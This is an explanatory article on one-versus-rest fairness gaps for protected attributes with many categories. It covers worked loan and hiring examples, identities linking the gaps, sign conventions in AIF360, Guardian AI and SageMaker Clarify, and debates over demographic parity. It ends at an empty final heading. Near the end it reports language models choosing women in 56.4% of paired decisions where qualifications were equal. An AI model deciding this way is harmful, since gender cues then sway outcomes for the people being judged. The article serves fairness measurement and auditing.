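# One-versus-rest fairness gaps for protected attributes with more than two categories

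## Protected attributes, outcome rates and the two-group gap

A fairness gap is the difference between the rates at which two groups receive some outcome, such as a loan, a job interview or release on bail. Auditors and researchers calculate these gaps to check whether groups fare differently in an organisation's records, or in the predictions of a statistical model trained on those records. When the groups are men and women, one subtraction is enough. Race and religion usually have more than two values, so the one-versus-rest method calculates a separate gap for each race or religion, between its rate and the rate for everyone else.

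A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, religion or sex, on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. The list differs from place to place. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, compared six international human rights instruments with US rules on lending and EU rules on hiring. Race and religion appear, under one wording or another, in all eight, disability in five and age in four. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, distinguish the legal category from the column of data that represents it. The column may be missing or may hold values guessed from other information, and any gap is measured between the groups as the column records them.

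A category is one value of a protected attribute, for example "Hindu" for religion. Suppose a dataset has $N$ records and the attribute has $m$ categories. Category $k$ contains $n_k$ records, and $y_k$ of those have the outcome. Two fractions then describe the category:

$$w_k = \frac{n_k}{N} \quad \text{(its share)}, \qquad r_k = \frac{y_k}{n_k} \quad \text{(its outcome rate)}.$$

The shares add up to 1, and the average of the outcome rates, weighted by these shares, is the outcome rate of the whole dataset, $r = \sum_k w_k r_k$.

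Take 1,000 loan applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. The lender approves 300 of the men and 160 of the women. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the outcome rates are 50% and 40%, and the two-group gap is

$$r_{\text{men}} - r_{\text{women}} = 0.50 - 0.40 = 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. Subtracting in the other order gives −10 points, so a report has to state which group comes first. Many authors drop the sign and give only the size, which is harmless as long as the reader can still tell who is behind.

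A gap of this kind is evidence about outcomes, not about how they came about. Grazioso and colleagues explain that, under EU law, a statistical disparity does not necessarily amount to discrimination. But it can create a presumption of discrimination, and the organisation must then prove that it treated people equally.

### Gaps in records and gaps in predictions

The gap in the loan example is a dataset gap, because it was calculated from recorded decisions, or labels. If the lender trains a model on those records and calculates the outcome rates from the model's predictions instead, the result is a model gap, which can be very different. For example, a crude model that uses only the applicant's sex might estimate a 50% chance of approval for every man and 40% for every woman. If the lender then approves everyone whose estimate exceeds 45%, every man gets a loan and no woman does, so a dataset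 gap of 10 points becomes a model gap of 100 points. Real models use more information, but a cut-off still turns modest differences in estimated probability into all-or-nothing decisions.

A careful evaluation therefore measures fairness in both the dataset and the model's predictions. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) describes FairPrep, a testing framework for methods that alter a dataset before training. FairPrep calculates fairness measures on the original and altered datasets, then trains a model on each and calculates the measures again from the predictions.

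Closing the dataset gap does help with the model gap, under conditions. In 2022 Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo, in *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets*, proved an upper limit on the model gap after their method has adjusted the training labels. They measure the gap as the highest category rate minus the lowest, taking the worst case if there are several possible outcomes. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

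$$\text{model gap} \le \varepsilon + 2\tau + 2d + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2LR/\delta)}{2 n_0}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the gap that the adjustment allows in the labels, and $\tau$ measures how far the model's average prediction for any category differs from that category's average adjusted label. $d$ measures how flexible the model is, since a very flexible model can memorise its training data. In the last term, $L$ is the number of possible outcomes, $R$ the number of categories and $n_0$ the number of training records in the smallest category. This term matters a good deal for race and religion. With two outcomes, seven categories and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 18 percentage points when the smallest category has 100 records and about 2 points when it has 10,000. The theorem therefore guarantees very little when a category is tiny, although the actual gap may be much smaller than the limit.

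### Demographic parity and the criteria that use the true label

Demographic parity is the condition that the outcome rate is the same in every category: $r_1 = r_2 = \dots = r_m$. The same condition applies to a model's predictions, with each category's outcome rate now defined as

$$r_k = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=k),$$

where $A$ is the protected attribute, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model predicts the outcome, and the vertical bar reads "given". Nothing in the formula refers to whether a prediction is correct. Grazioso and colleagues regard this as an advantage where the truth is unavailable or the records of it are unreliable. It is a drawback in medicine, where a disease may really be more common in one sex and equal rates of diagnosis would be wrong. It also leaves room for carelessness: a lender could vet one category's applicants closely, approve another's at random, and still satisfy demographic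 parity by approving the same fraction of each.

Two other families of criteria use the true label, $Y$, which is what actually happened or would have happened, such as whether the borrower repaid or the defendant reoffended. One family compares error rates. In lending, the true positive rate is the model's approval rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is its approval rate among people who would default. Equalized odds holds when both rates are the same in every category. Equal opportunity is weaker and covers only the true positive rate, so creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval whatever their category.

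The remaining family compares the reliability of predictions. Its best-known member is predictive parity, which compares the share of approved applicants who repay. If 90% of approved applicants in one category repay and 70% in another, approval is a less reliable sign of repayment in the second category, and predictive parity fails. A model that exactly reproduces the recorded outcomes will satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, even if the records, and therefore its predictions, reflect past discrimination.

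When true outcome rates differ between categories, these criteria generally cannot all hold at once. The invented figures below show why. The model has the same error rates in both categories, which differ only in the number of people who would repay.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 16 |
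| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Outcome rate (approvals) | 50% | 32% |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 50% |

Equalized odds holds, but demographic parity misses by 18 points and predictive parity by 30. Fairness criteria also conflicted in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had classed Black defendants as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The developer answered that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Grazioso and colleagues note that both claims can be true. An auditor therefore has to choose a criterion on grounds other than arithmetic.

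### Why one subtraction fails for race and religion

Demographic parity extends to any number of categories, since it only requires all the rates to be equal. Stating how unequal the rates are is harder with more than two categories, because $m$ categories form $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Two categories make one pair, the six race categories in the COMPAS data make 15, and seven categories make 21. The next example uses an invented set of 10,000 loan applications, sorted by religion.

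| Category | Records | Share | Approved | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 6,000 | 60% | 3,000 | 50% |
| Muslim | 2,000 | 20% | 800 | 40% |
| Christian | 800 | 8% | 440 | 55% |
| Sikh | 600 | 6% | 300 | 50% |
| Buddhist | 300 | 3% | 135 | 45% |
| Jain | 200 | 2% | 120 | 60% |
| Other | 100 | 1% | 35 | 35% |

The lender's seven categories produce 21 pairwise gaps, which can be reported in several ways. Hindus and Sikhs have the same outcome rate, so their gap is zero. Hindus and Muslims, who together make up 80% of applicants, are 10 points apart, but that figure leaves out the other five categories. The widest gap, the highest rate minus the lowest, is 25 points, and it depends entirely on the Jain and "Other" categories, which together hold 3% of the records. The average size of the 21 gaps is about 10.5 points, but this gives the Jain–"Other" comparison as much weight as the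 Hindu–Muslim one. All four figures are correct, so a lender free to choose among them could report the most flattering.

### Reducing the attribute to two values

Analysts commonly avoid the problem by reducing the attribute to two values. They can drop every category except two. Keeping only Hindus and Muslims, for example, gives a gap of 10 points and no information on the other 2,000 applicants. Or they can merge categories. Comparing Hindus with all 4,000 non-Hindus gives 50% against 45.75%, a gap of only 4.25 points, although outcome rates within the merged group range from 35% to 60%. This is the one-versus-rest gap for Hindus, and analysts who stop there leave the other six gaps uncalculated.

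Most studies that use the COMPAS data reduce race to two groups. Simson and colleagues examined 69 publications that used the data and could determine how 59 of them handled race. Of these, 38 dropped categories, 20 merged them and one left them unchanged. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained. Only the study that left the categories unchanged kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate categories. The publications run only to 2021, but a further check of work from 2023 found largely the same practices.

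Two-group comparisons persist in recent work. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested eight methods for reducing unfairness in models trained on synthetic data, meaning artificial records generated with enough random noise to protect the privacy of the real people behind them. They removed every defendant in COMPAS who was neither African-American nor Caucasian, which left 5,050 records. They also recoded race as white or not white in two datasets for predicting income, although their main tests there used gender. They did this because most of the methods were developed for attributes with two values, and their software toolkit supports only such attributes. That is a fair reason for a benchmark, but it limits the COMPAS findings on race to two of the six categories in the original data. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness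 Reward Models*, similarly restricted their study of decisions by language models. They compared African American with white defendants, and online comments that mention Christians with comments that mention Muslims, so their fairness results don't cover other religions.

The textbook formulas are part of the explanation. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) surveyed existing measures and list four whose standard forms are defined for one attribute with two values: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity. All four can be extended beyond this case. They warn that forcing an attribute with many values into two may misstate the level of discrimination.

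In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) trained a model on COMPAS with a penalty for differences between its predictions for Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants. The difference between those two groups shrank, but disparities among the separate ethnic categories remained. Measuring only the two-group gap would have hidden them. The study itself merged Asian and Native American defendants into "Other" for its main analysis because together they made up less than 1% of the sample.

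How a study splits an attribute into two groups can also change which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues found that nine articles had prepared a dataset on telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank in seven ways, including three ways of splitting age into two groups. They trained 13 models under each preparation and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.75 between preparations, but rankings by fairness, measured with equalized odds, had an average correlation of only 0.04. The split is probably not the only cause, since the articles also used different versions of the data and treated different attributes as protected.

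One reasonable motive for the shortcut is that rates for small categories are unstable. In the invented loan data, five more approvals would raise the approval rate for "Other" from 35% to 40%. Merging the 100 applicants in "Other" with 3,900 others produces a more stable rate, but that rate describes the combined group and doesn't make the estimate for "Other" any more precise. Simson and colleagues recommend keeping small groups in the analysis and reporting the uncertainty alongside the difference.

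## Calculating one gap for each category

The one-versus-rest method keeps every category in the data and repeats the two-group subtraction for each of them. For a given category, "the rest" means all records outside it, pooled into one group. If $y$ is the total number of records with the outcome, the rest of category $k$ contains $N - n_k$ records, and $y - y_k$ of those have the outcome. The one-versus-rest gap is then

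$$g_k = r_k - r_{\text{rest}(k)} = \frac{y_k}{n_k} - \frac{y - y_k}{N - n_k}.$$

A category with a negative gap receives the outcome less often than everyone else, and one with a positive gap receives it more often.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in three categories, A, B and C, and approves 420 of them. Category A has 250 applicants and 75 approvals, so its outcome rate is 30%. The other 750 applicants have 345 approvals, a rate of 46%. The gap for A is 30 − 46 = −16 points. The gap for B is B's outcome rate minus the rate for A and C combined, and the gap for C is calculated the same way.

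| Category | Applicants | Approved | Outcome rate | Applicants in the rest | Approved in the rest | Rate of the rest | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 75 | 30% | 750 | 345 | 46.0% | −16.0 |
| B | 350 | 105 | 30% | 650 | 315 | 48.5% | −18.5 |
| C | 400 | 240 | 60% | 600 | 180 | 30.0% | +30.0 |

Pooling weights each category by its number of people, so averaging the other categories' rates instead is a mistake. For B, the average of A's 30% and C's 60% is 45%, but the pooled rate is 48.5% because C has more applicants than A.

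A and B have the same outcome rate but different gaps because B is larger, not because the lender treats them differently. Removing B leaves a pool in which C's high rate counts for more. The pool can also combine very different rates. A is 16 points behind the rest, whose pooled rate is 46%, but no category has that rate, and A is level with B and 30 points behind C. Grazioso and colleagues object to one-versus-rest comparisons because merging the remaining categories into one baseline can hide differences among them. Their objection is about outcomes with several values, but it applies equally to groups of people.

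### A shorter formula

The gap can also be written in terms of the overall outcome rate $r$, which an analyst needs to calculate only once. The overall rate is a weighted average of the category and its rest:

$$r = w_k r_k + (1 - w_k)\, r_{\text{rest}(k)}.$$

Solving for the rate of the rest gives

$$r_{\text{rest}(k)} = \frac{r - w_k r_k}{1 - w_k},$$

and subtracting this from $r_k$ gives

$$g_k = \frac{(1 - w_k) r_k - r + w_k r_k}{1 - w_k} = \frac{r_k - r}{1 - w_k}.$$

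The overall rate in the example is 42%. A's rate is 12 points below it and A's share is 0.25, so its gap is −12/0.75 = −16 points. B's gap is −12/0.65 = −18.5, and C's is 18/0.60 = 30. The formula also reproduces the figure for Hindus in the earlier dataset of seven religions. Their rate of 50% is 1.7 points above the overall 48.3%, and dividing by 0.4 gives 4.25 points.

Since $1 - w_k$ is positive, a category's rate is below the rate for the rest exactly when it is below the overall rate. Dividing by $1 - w_k$ makes the gap larger than the category's distance from the overall rate, much larger for a big category and slightly larger for a small one. For a category with 2% of the records, the gap is about 2% larger.

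### Why the gaps are not independent

Multiplying both sides of the short formula by $w_k(1 - w_k)$ gives

$$w_k(1 - w_k)\, g_k = w_k (r_k - r).$$

Adding this up over all the categories makes the right-hand side $\sum_k w_k r_k - r \sum_k w_k = r - r = 0$. Therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k (1 - w_k)\, g_k = 0.$$

This identity is easier to see in numbers of people. If the lender had approved every category at the overall rate of 42%, A would have had 105 approvals, B 147 and C 168. A actually had 30 fewer, B 42 fewer and C 72 more. These differences must cancel because the total number of approvals is the same in both cases. Dividing the differences by $N$ gives the three terms of the identity, −0.030, −0.042 and +0.072.

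So once the shares are known, any $m - 1$ of the gaps determine the last one. In the example, the gaps for A and B give a gap for C of (0.030 + 0.042)/(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.30. This also means that the gaps can't all be negative, and that one category can't have a nonzero gap while all the others are zero. But the unweighted gaps don't have to sum to zero, and in the example they add up to −4.5 points.

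If a report gives each category's share $w_k$ and the overall rate $r$ along with the gaps, a reader can recover every category's outcome rate and then make any other comparison. Rearranging the short formula gives $r_k = r + (1 - w_k) g_k$. If every gap is zero, every rate equals $r$, which is demographic parity.

With two categories, the rest of each category is the other one, so $g_1 = r_1 - r_2$ and $g_2 = r_2 - r_1$. These are the ordinary gap with opposite signs, so either one determines the other and a single subtraction is enough.

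### The formula in the research literature

*Towards Fairness and Privacy* (2024) lists three ways to compare more than two groups, which it attributes to Žliobaitė: each group with every other, each group with the rest, and all groups with the unprivileged one. Žliobaitė described them in words. *Towards Fairness and Privacy* puts the measurement into mathematical form but uses the pairwise comparison, partly because it doesn't assume which group is unprivileged. One-versus-rest gaps don't assume this either, and they produce fewer numbers (seven instead of 21 for seven categories), but they compare each category with a mix of all the others.

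Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, wrote out the subtraction for one category at a time. For a dataset $D$ and an attribute $X_i$ with a privileged value $a$, they define the statistical parity difference as

$$SPD_i^{+}(D) = p^{+}(D_{X_i = a}) - p^{+}(D_{X_i \neq a}),$$

where $p^{+}$ is the fraction of records with the favourable outcome. This is $g_k$ in other notation. Their illustration has three races and compares Caucasians with everyone who is not Caucasian. But they apply the formula only to the privileged value, and don't repeat it for the other categories.

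In the *Titanic* data, first-class passengers survived at a rate 31.5 percentage points higher than second- and third-class passengers combined. This gap doesn't show how second class compared with third, because with three classes, two of the gaps are independent. Even a reader who knew each class's share of the passengers would need one more gap to work out that comparison.

Missing data, the study's main subject, also affects the calculation. In a US census dataset, the percentage of white people earning over $50,000 was 10.1 points higher than the percentage of everyone else. The gap was 3.6 points among the 7.4% of records with a missing value, and 10.4 points among complete records. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues made six such comparisons across three datasets, and the incomplete records had the smaller gap in all six. Several fairness toolkits of the time dropped incomplete records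 automatically. In the census dataset, that would have changed the overall gap only slightly, from 10.1 to 10.4 points, but an analyst should at least state which records are counted in $N$.

### Ratios

An auditor can divide the two rates instead of subtracting them:

$$\rho_k = \frac{r_k}{r_{\text{rest}(k)}}.$$

The gap can also be a ratio, the category's rate divided by the rate for the rest, so equal rates give 1 instead of 0. In the loan example, the ratios are 0.65 for A, 0.62 for B and 2.00 for C. Ratios are more informative than differences when the outcome is rare. Rates of 1% and 2% are only one percentage point apart, but people in one group are twice as likely to get the outcome. A ratio is undefined if nobody in the rest has the outcome, and it is unstable if very few do.

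Ratios also depend on which outcome the auditor counts. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues show that swapping the favourable and unfavourable outcomes only reverses the sign of a difference. The lender refuses 70% of A's applicants and 54% of the rest, so the gap in refusals is +16 points, the same size as the gap in approvals. But the ratio of refusals is 1.30, while the inverse of the approval ratio of 0.65 is 1.53, so A's disadvantage looks larger in approvals than in refusals, although the decisions are identical. The favourable outcome is not always obvious. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that a low income becomes the favourable label if a model uses the census data to award a subsidy.

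### True positive and false positive rates

The same subtraction works for error rates, as long as the category and its rest both contain only the relevant people. The gap in true positive rates is

$$g_k^{\text{TPR}} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=k) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A \neq k),$$

and replacing $Y=1$ with $Y=0$ gives the gap in false positive rates. The next table divides the 1,000 applicants by whether they would repay, with the same approvals as before. The division is invented. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and has to estimate it.

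| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Approved, would repay | 60 | 90 | 210 |
| True positive rate | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| True positive rate of the rest | 66.7% | 60% | 50% |
| **Gap in true positive rates (points)** | **−26.7** | **0** | **+20.0** |
| Would default | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Approved, would default | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 7.5% | 30% |
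| False positive rate of the rest | 15% | 22.5% | 10% |
| **Gap in false positive rates (points)** | **0** | **−15.0** | **+20.0** |

A and B had similar gaps in overall approval rate, at −16.0 and −18.5 points, but their gaps among creditworthy applicants are quite different. Creditworthy applicants in A are far less likely to get a loan than those outside A, while creditworthy applicants in B are as likely to get one as those outside B. B's overall approval rate is low because only 43% of its applicants would repay, against 69% of the rest, and because the lender rejects a larger share of future defaulters in B than elsewhere.

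The short formula and the identity still hold, but the shares must come from the same restricted set of people. B makes up 35% of all applicants, 25% of those who would repay and 50% of those who would default. Using 35% throughout would give wrong answers.

### AIF360 and the reversed sign

AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, has a function called `one_vs_rest`. The user supplies a measure, such as the statistical parity difference, and the function applies it to each group in turn, with that group as privileged and the rest as unprivileged. Here, "privileged" only marks a position in the subtraction, since every group gets the label once.

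AIF360 defines the statistical parity difference as the unprivileged rate minus the privileged rate. `one_vs_rest` treats each group as the privileged one, so it returns the rate of the rest minus the rate of the group, or $-g_k$.

The documentation's example uses a German dataset of people with good or bad credit. It forms four groups from sex and age, each coded 0 or 1, and prints four values that round to 0.165, 0.003, 0.096 and −0.098. The documentation doesn't include counts, but the reconstructed counts below reproduce all four values.

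| Group (sex, age) | Good credit | Records | Outcome rate | Rate of the rest | AIF360 output | One-versus-rest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 58 | 105 | 55.2% | 71.7% | 0.165 | −16.5 |
| (0, 1) | 143 | 205 | 69.8% | 70.1% | 0.003 | −0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 52 | 85 | 61.2% | 70.8% | 0.096 | −9.6 |
| (1, 1) | 447 | 605 | 73.9% | 64.1% | −0.098 | +9.8 |

The sign is the reverse of the one given by the definition used here. Someone who took a positive number to mean an advantage would conclude that the group with the lowest rate of good credit was doing best. Checking that the weighted sum is zero can't reveal this mistake, because the sum is still zero when every sign is reversed.

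The function forms a group for every combination of values of the protected attributes the user names, or of all the protected attributes if the user names none, so an analyst who wants gaps by religion has to specify religion alone. AIF360 calculates the statistical parity difference from the recorded outcomes, which measures the dataset, unless the user also supplies predictions, in which case it ignores the recorded outcomes and measures the model. The user can also replace the outcome rate with another measure, such as accuracy, which the documentation uses as an example.

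Another toolkit, described in MAMMOth's *analysis methods*, builds on AIF360 and converts an attribute with several values into one yes-or-no column per category. Comparing the "yes" and "no" groups in each column gives the same one-versus-rest comparison.

### Oracle's library

In *Source code for guardian_ai.fairness.metrics.model*, Oracle's Guardian AI library averages the absolute differences between every pair of subgroups by default. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics* instead describes the default as a one-versus-rest method, which measures the difference between each subgroup and the rest of the subgroups, then returns the average.

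For A, B and C, the pairwise differences are 0, 30 and 30 points, which average 20.0, while the sizes of the one-versus-rest gaps average 21.5. The averages are close here, but the library compares pairs of categories instead of comparing each category with the rest, and its figures have no sign to show which group is behind. The main worked example in the user guide doesn't reveal this problem because it compares men with women, and with only two categories the pairwise and one-versus-rest differences have the same size. Users can request the separate values instead of an average, but the library then returns one value per pair rather than one per category.

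### Amazon SageMaker Clarify

Clarify, a bias-measurement service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, calls a sensitive attribute or group a "facet". AWS's *Analysis Configuration Files* explains that if the user names a categorical attribute without choosing a value, Clarify calculates its measures for every unique value in turn. A published *Analysis Report* shows the result for customer reviews of clothing, with product type as the attribute. Product type is not a protected attribute, but the arithmetic is the same. Clarify compared the fraction of positive reviews for each of 18 product types with the fraction for all the others.

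In AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics*, a positive difference in proportions of labels means that the favoured group, "facet a", has the higher outcome rate, and a positive class imbalance means that facet a has more records. The class imbalance is positive for all 18 product types. If facet a were the product type, each of the 18 would contain more than half of the reviews, which is impossible. Facet a must therefore be the rest, so the reported difference is the rest minus the category. The largest value, 0.110 for a type called "Trend", means that the share of positive reviews was 11 percentage points lower for Trend than for the other types combined.

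AWS's descriptions of the group that the user names could confuse readers. The configuration guide calls it the group "that bias favors", while AWS's *Parameters to Monitor Bias Drift* calls it the one used "to measure bias against".

The identity can also be used to check the clothing report. Class imbalance is the share of the rest minus the share of the category, or $1 - 2w_k$, so a reader can recover every share from it without seeing the data. The 18 differences, weighted by $w_k(1-w_k)$, sum to zero apart from rounding. A clearly non-zero sum would have meant that the report left out a category, used different records for different rows or compared categories with something other than the rest.

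AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it. In *Clarify availability change*, AWS advises users to calculate the bias measures themselves with standard Python libraries, since the formulas need only simple counts. Calculating one-versus-rest gaps takes a few lines of code. The A, B and C data can be used to test any implementation, which should return −16.0, −18.5 and +30.0 points. If all three signs are reversed, the code subtracts in the other order, and if it returns 0, 30 and 30, it is comparing pairs.

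## What follows when every gap is zero

Every one-versus-rest gap is zero if and only if all categories have the same outcome rate. The proof assumes at least two categories, none of them empty, so each share $w_k$ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose every gap is zero. The short formula then gives

$$g_k = \frac{r_k - r}{1 - w_k} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_k = r$$

for each category, so all the rates equal the overall rate. Now suppose instead that all the rates equal some number $c$. The rest of any category is a pool of categories that each have the rate $c$, so the pool has it too, and the gap is $c - c = 0$.

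For a yes/no outcome, equal rates also mean that the outcome and the attribute are statistically independent. Two variables are independent when the fraction of records with any combination of values is the product of the separate fractions. With equal rates,

$$P(A=k,\, Y=1) = w_k r_k = w_k r = P(A=k)\,P(Y=1),$$

and the same holds for records without the outcome, since $w_k(1-r_k) = w_k(1-r)$. Conversely, independence means $w_k r_k = w_k r$, and dividing by $w_k$ gives equal rates. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of an open-source toolkit, defines demographic parity for predictions in the same way. Outcomes with three or more values need more than this, because equal rates for one value leave the others free to differ.

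Independence also means that each category's share of approvals equals its share of applicants. If every gap is zero, a category with 20% of the applicants receives 20% of the approvals. In the invented loan data with seven religions, Muslims are 20% of applicants but only 16.6% of those approved.

Gaps in real data are rarely exactly zero, even when the lender is even-handed. A category with 25 applicants can only have a rate that is a multiple of 4%, so it can't match an overall rate of 42%. Auditors therefore accept gaps within some tolerance.

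### How many zeros are enough

The weighted gaps add up to zero, so if $m-1$ gaps are exactly zero, the last one is too. If they are only close to zero, the last one can still be large. With the shares in the loan data, gaps of +1 point for six religions would imply a gap of about −58 points for "Other", which has 1% of the records.

A single zero proves very little. In the next example, 400 people apply for a loan.

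| Category | Share | Outcome rate | Rate of the rest | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25% | 70% | 43.3% | +26.7 |
| E | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| F | 25% | 30% | 56.7% | −26.7 |

E's gap is zero because D's high rate and F's low rate average to 50% in the pool. A lender that published only this gap would report a correct figure but omit that D's applicants are more than twice as likely to succeed as F's.

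E's zero gap also depends on the relative sizes of the other categories. If D's share rose to 35% and F's fell to 15%, with all three rates unchanged, applicants outside E would have a combined rate of 58%. E's gap would then be −8 points, even though nothing had changed for E's applicants. So a report that the gap is zero is useful for describing a dataset only if it covers every category.

### Reading the signs

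If the gaps are not all zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative, because the weighted gaps sum to zero. The table below lists the gaps for all seven religions. The last column compares each religion's approvals with the number it would have had at the overall rate of 48.3%.

| Category | Outcome rate | Gap (points) | Approvals above or below the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
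| Hindu | 50% | +4.3 | +102 |
| Muslim | 40% | −10.4 | −166 |
| Christian | 55% | +7.3 | +54 |
| Sikh | 50% | +1.8 | +10 |
| Buddhist | 45% | −3.4 | −10 |
| Jain | 60% | +11.9 | +23 |
| Other | 35% | −13.4 | −13 |

A category's gap is positive when its rate is above the overall rate and negative when it is below, so a category with a positive gap always has a higher rate than one with a negative gap. When two gaps have the same sign, their order may not match the order of the rates, because each gap also depends on the category's share of the records. For example, a category with half the records and a rate 4 points below the overall rate has a gap of −8, while one with 5% of the records and a rate 6 points below has a gap of −6.3.

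The largest gap also doesn't always affect the most people. "Other" has the largest negative gap, but Muslims account for 166 of the 189 missing approvals across the three lagging categories. An auditor looking for the worst treatment would start with "Other", though its rate is uncertain because it is based on 100 people, while an auditor looking for the most lost loans would start with Muslims.

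A positive gap is not evidence of favouritism either. If a lender approves 30% of one category and 50% of each of the others, all the others have positive gaps, although the lender treats them identically. Only the category that is behind has a negative gap. In the earlier example with A, B and C, C is ahead and is the only category with a positive gap.

### Equal overall, unequal in every job

If every gap is zero, the overall rates are equal, but the dataset may not be "equitable". That judgment can change when the records are divided into strata, which are subsets such as jobs, departments or income bands. Suppose an employer fills two kinds of job and receives 100 applications from category A and 100 from everyone else.

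| | Job 1: hired / applicants | Job 2: hired / applicants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 / 80 (60%) | 2 / 20 (10%) | 50 / 100 (50%) |
| The rest | 18 / 20 (90%) | 32 / 80 (40%) | 50 / 100 (50%) |
| **A's gap (points)** | **−30** | **−30** | **0** |

If the rest is a single category, every overall gap in this dataset is zero, but A's hiring rate is 30 percentage points lower than the rest's in both jobs. The overall rates match only because most of A's applicants applied for job 1, where the employer hires a much larger share of applicants. If A's applicants had applied for the two jobs in the same proportions as the rest, with A's success rate in each job unchanged, the employer would have hired 20% of them.

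This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within subsets disappears or reverses when they are combined. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, but women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Of 85 departments, four showed bias against women and six showed bias against men. An analyst who saw only the university-wide rates would have drawn the wrong conclusion about most departments.

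The stricter condition that deals with such cases is conditional demographic parity. It requires equal rates within each stratum $s$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=k,\, S=s) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } s.$$

In one-versus-rest terms, an analyst calculates the gaps separately for each stratum and requires all of them to be zero. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) traces the measure to legal scholars who wanted to align fairness testing with the "gold standard" of the European Court of Justice.

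Neither condition implies the other. The table above satisfies overall parity but not conditional parity. Now suppose the applications stay the same, but the employer hires 66% of applicants to job 1 and 34% of applicants to job 2 in every category. Conditional parity holds, but A's overall hiring rate is 59.6% and the rate for the rest is 40.4%, a gap of 19.2 points. Conditional parity guarantees overall parity if every category applies to the jobs in the same proportions.

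The result therefore depends on the choice of strata, which cannot be settled by arithmetic. If applicants chose freely between the jobs, the 19.2 points may reflect their choices. If the employer steered people outside A towards job 2, comparing within jobs hides the treatment that an auditor should find. Grazioso and colleagues note more generally that conditioning on a variable that stands in for the protected attribute can mask a disparity. In their view, deciding that a variable is a legitimate ground for different outcomes is itself a value judgement. Finer strata also contain fewer people, so more of their gaps arise by chance.

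### The dispute over equal rates

Equal rates don't rule out discrimination, and an organisation can sometimes defend unequal rates under EU law. As Grazioso and colleagues explain, a neutral-looking practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is objectively justified by a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

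Some legitimate differences are easy to accept. *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a synagogue, which may lawfully require its rabbis to be Jewish. If people of other religions apply and the synagogue hires a rabbi, its gaps by religion can't be zero. The article reports a test of whether language models recognise such cases, using 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Two models with nearly perfect scores on popular fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on this one. The researchers object that a system can pass for fair by ignoring differences that matter.

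Rozado (2026) objects from the opposite direction in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. He worries that a system enforcing strict demographic parity might treat similar individuals unequally. For example, a lender could close a gap by lowering the credit-score cut-off for applicants of one religion, but two applicants with the same score could then get different decisions. Defenders of group fairness reply that different treatment is sometimes justified to correct for existing inequalities, so the two sides disagree about ethics rather than measurement.

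Even so, Rozado recommends monitoring outcomes by group, and his own experiment shows that equal rates are a good benchmark when the groups are equally qualified. He asked 20 language models to choose between pairs of candidates, and presented each pair twice with the gender labels swapped, so men and women had identical qualifications overall. For favourable outcomes such as promotions and loans, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of cases. Because qualifications were equal by design, the difference is strong evidence that the gender cues influenced the choice, but in records of real applicants, qualifications are almost never balanced this way.

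Fairlearn's documentation says that an analyst who uses demographic parity as a standard must believe either that the data misrepresent the world, as when a biased employer has filtered out qualified women, or that the data are accurate but the situation they describe is unjust. If neither is true, equal rates may not be a meaningful measure of fairness. The documentation adds that careless selection also harms a group later, because people hired at random perform worse on average, which gives their group a bad track record for the next round of hiring.

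When no true label is available, practitioners and legal frameworks widely rely on equal rates, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026). The lack of a label is a good reason to calculate the gaps and to ask for an explanation when they are large, but a weaker reason to call a dataset equitable when they are zero, since the employer with two jobs would pass that test.

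### Balanced data and unbalanced models

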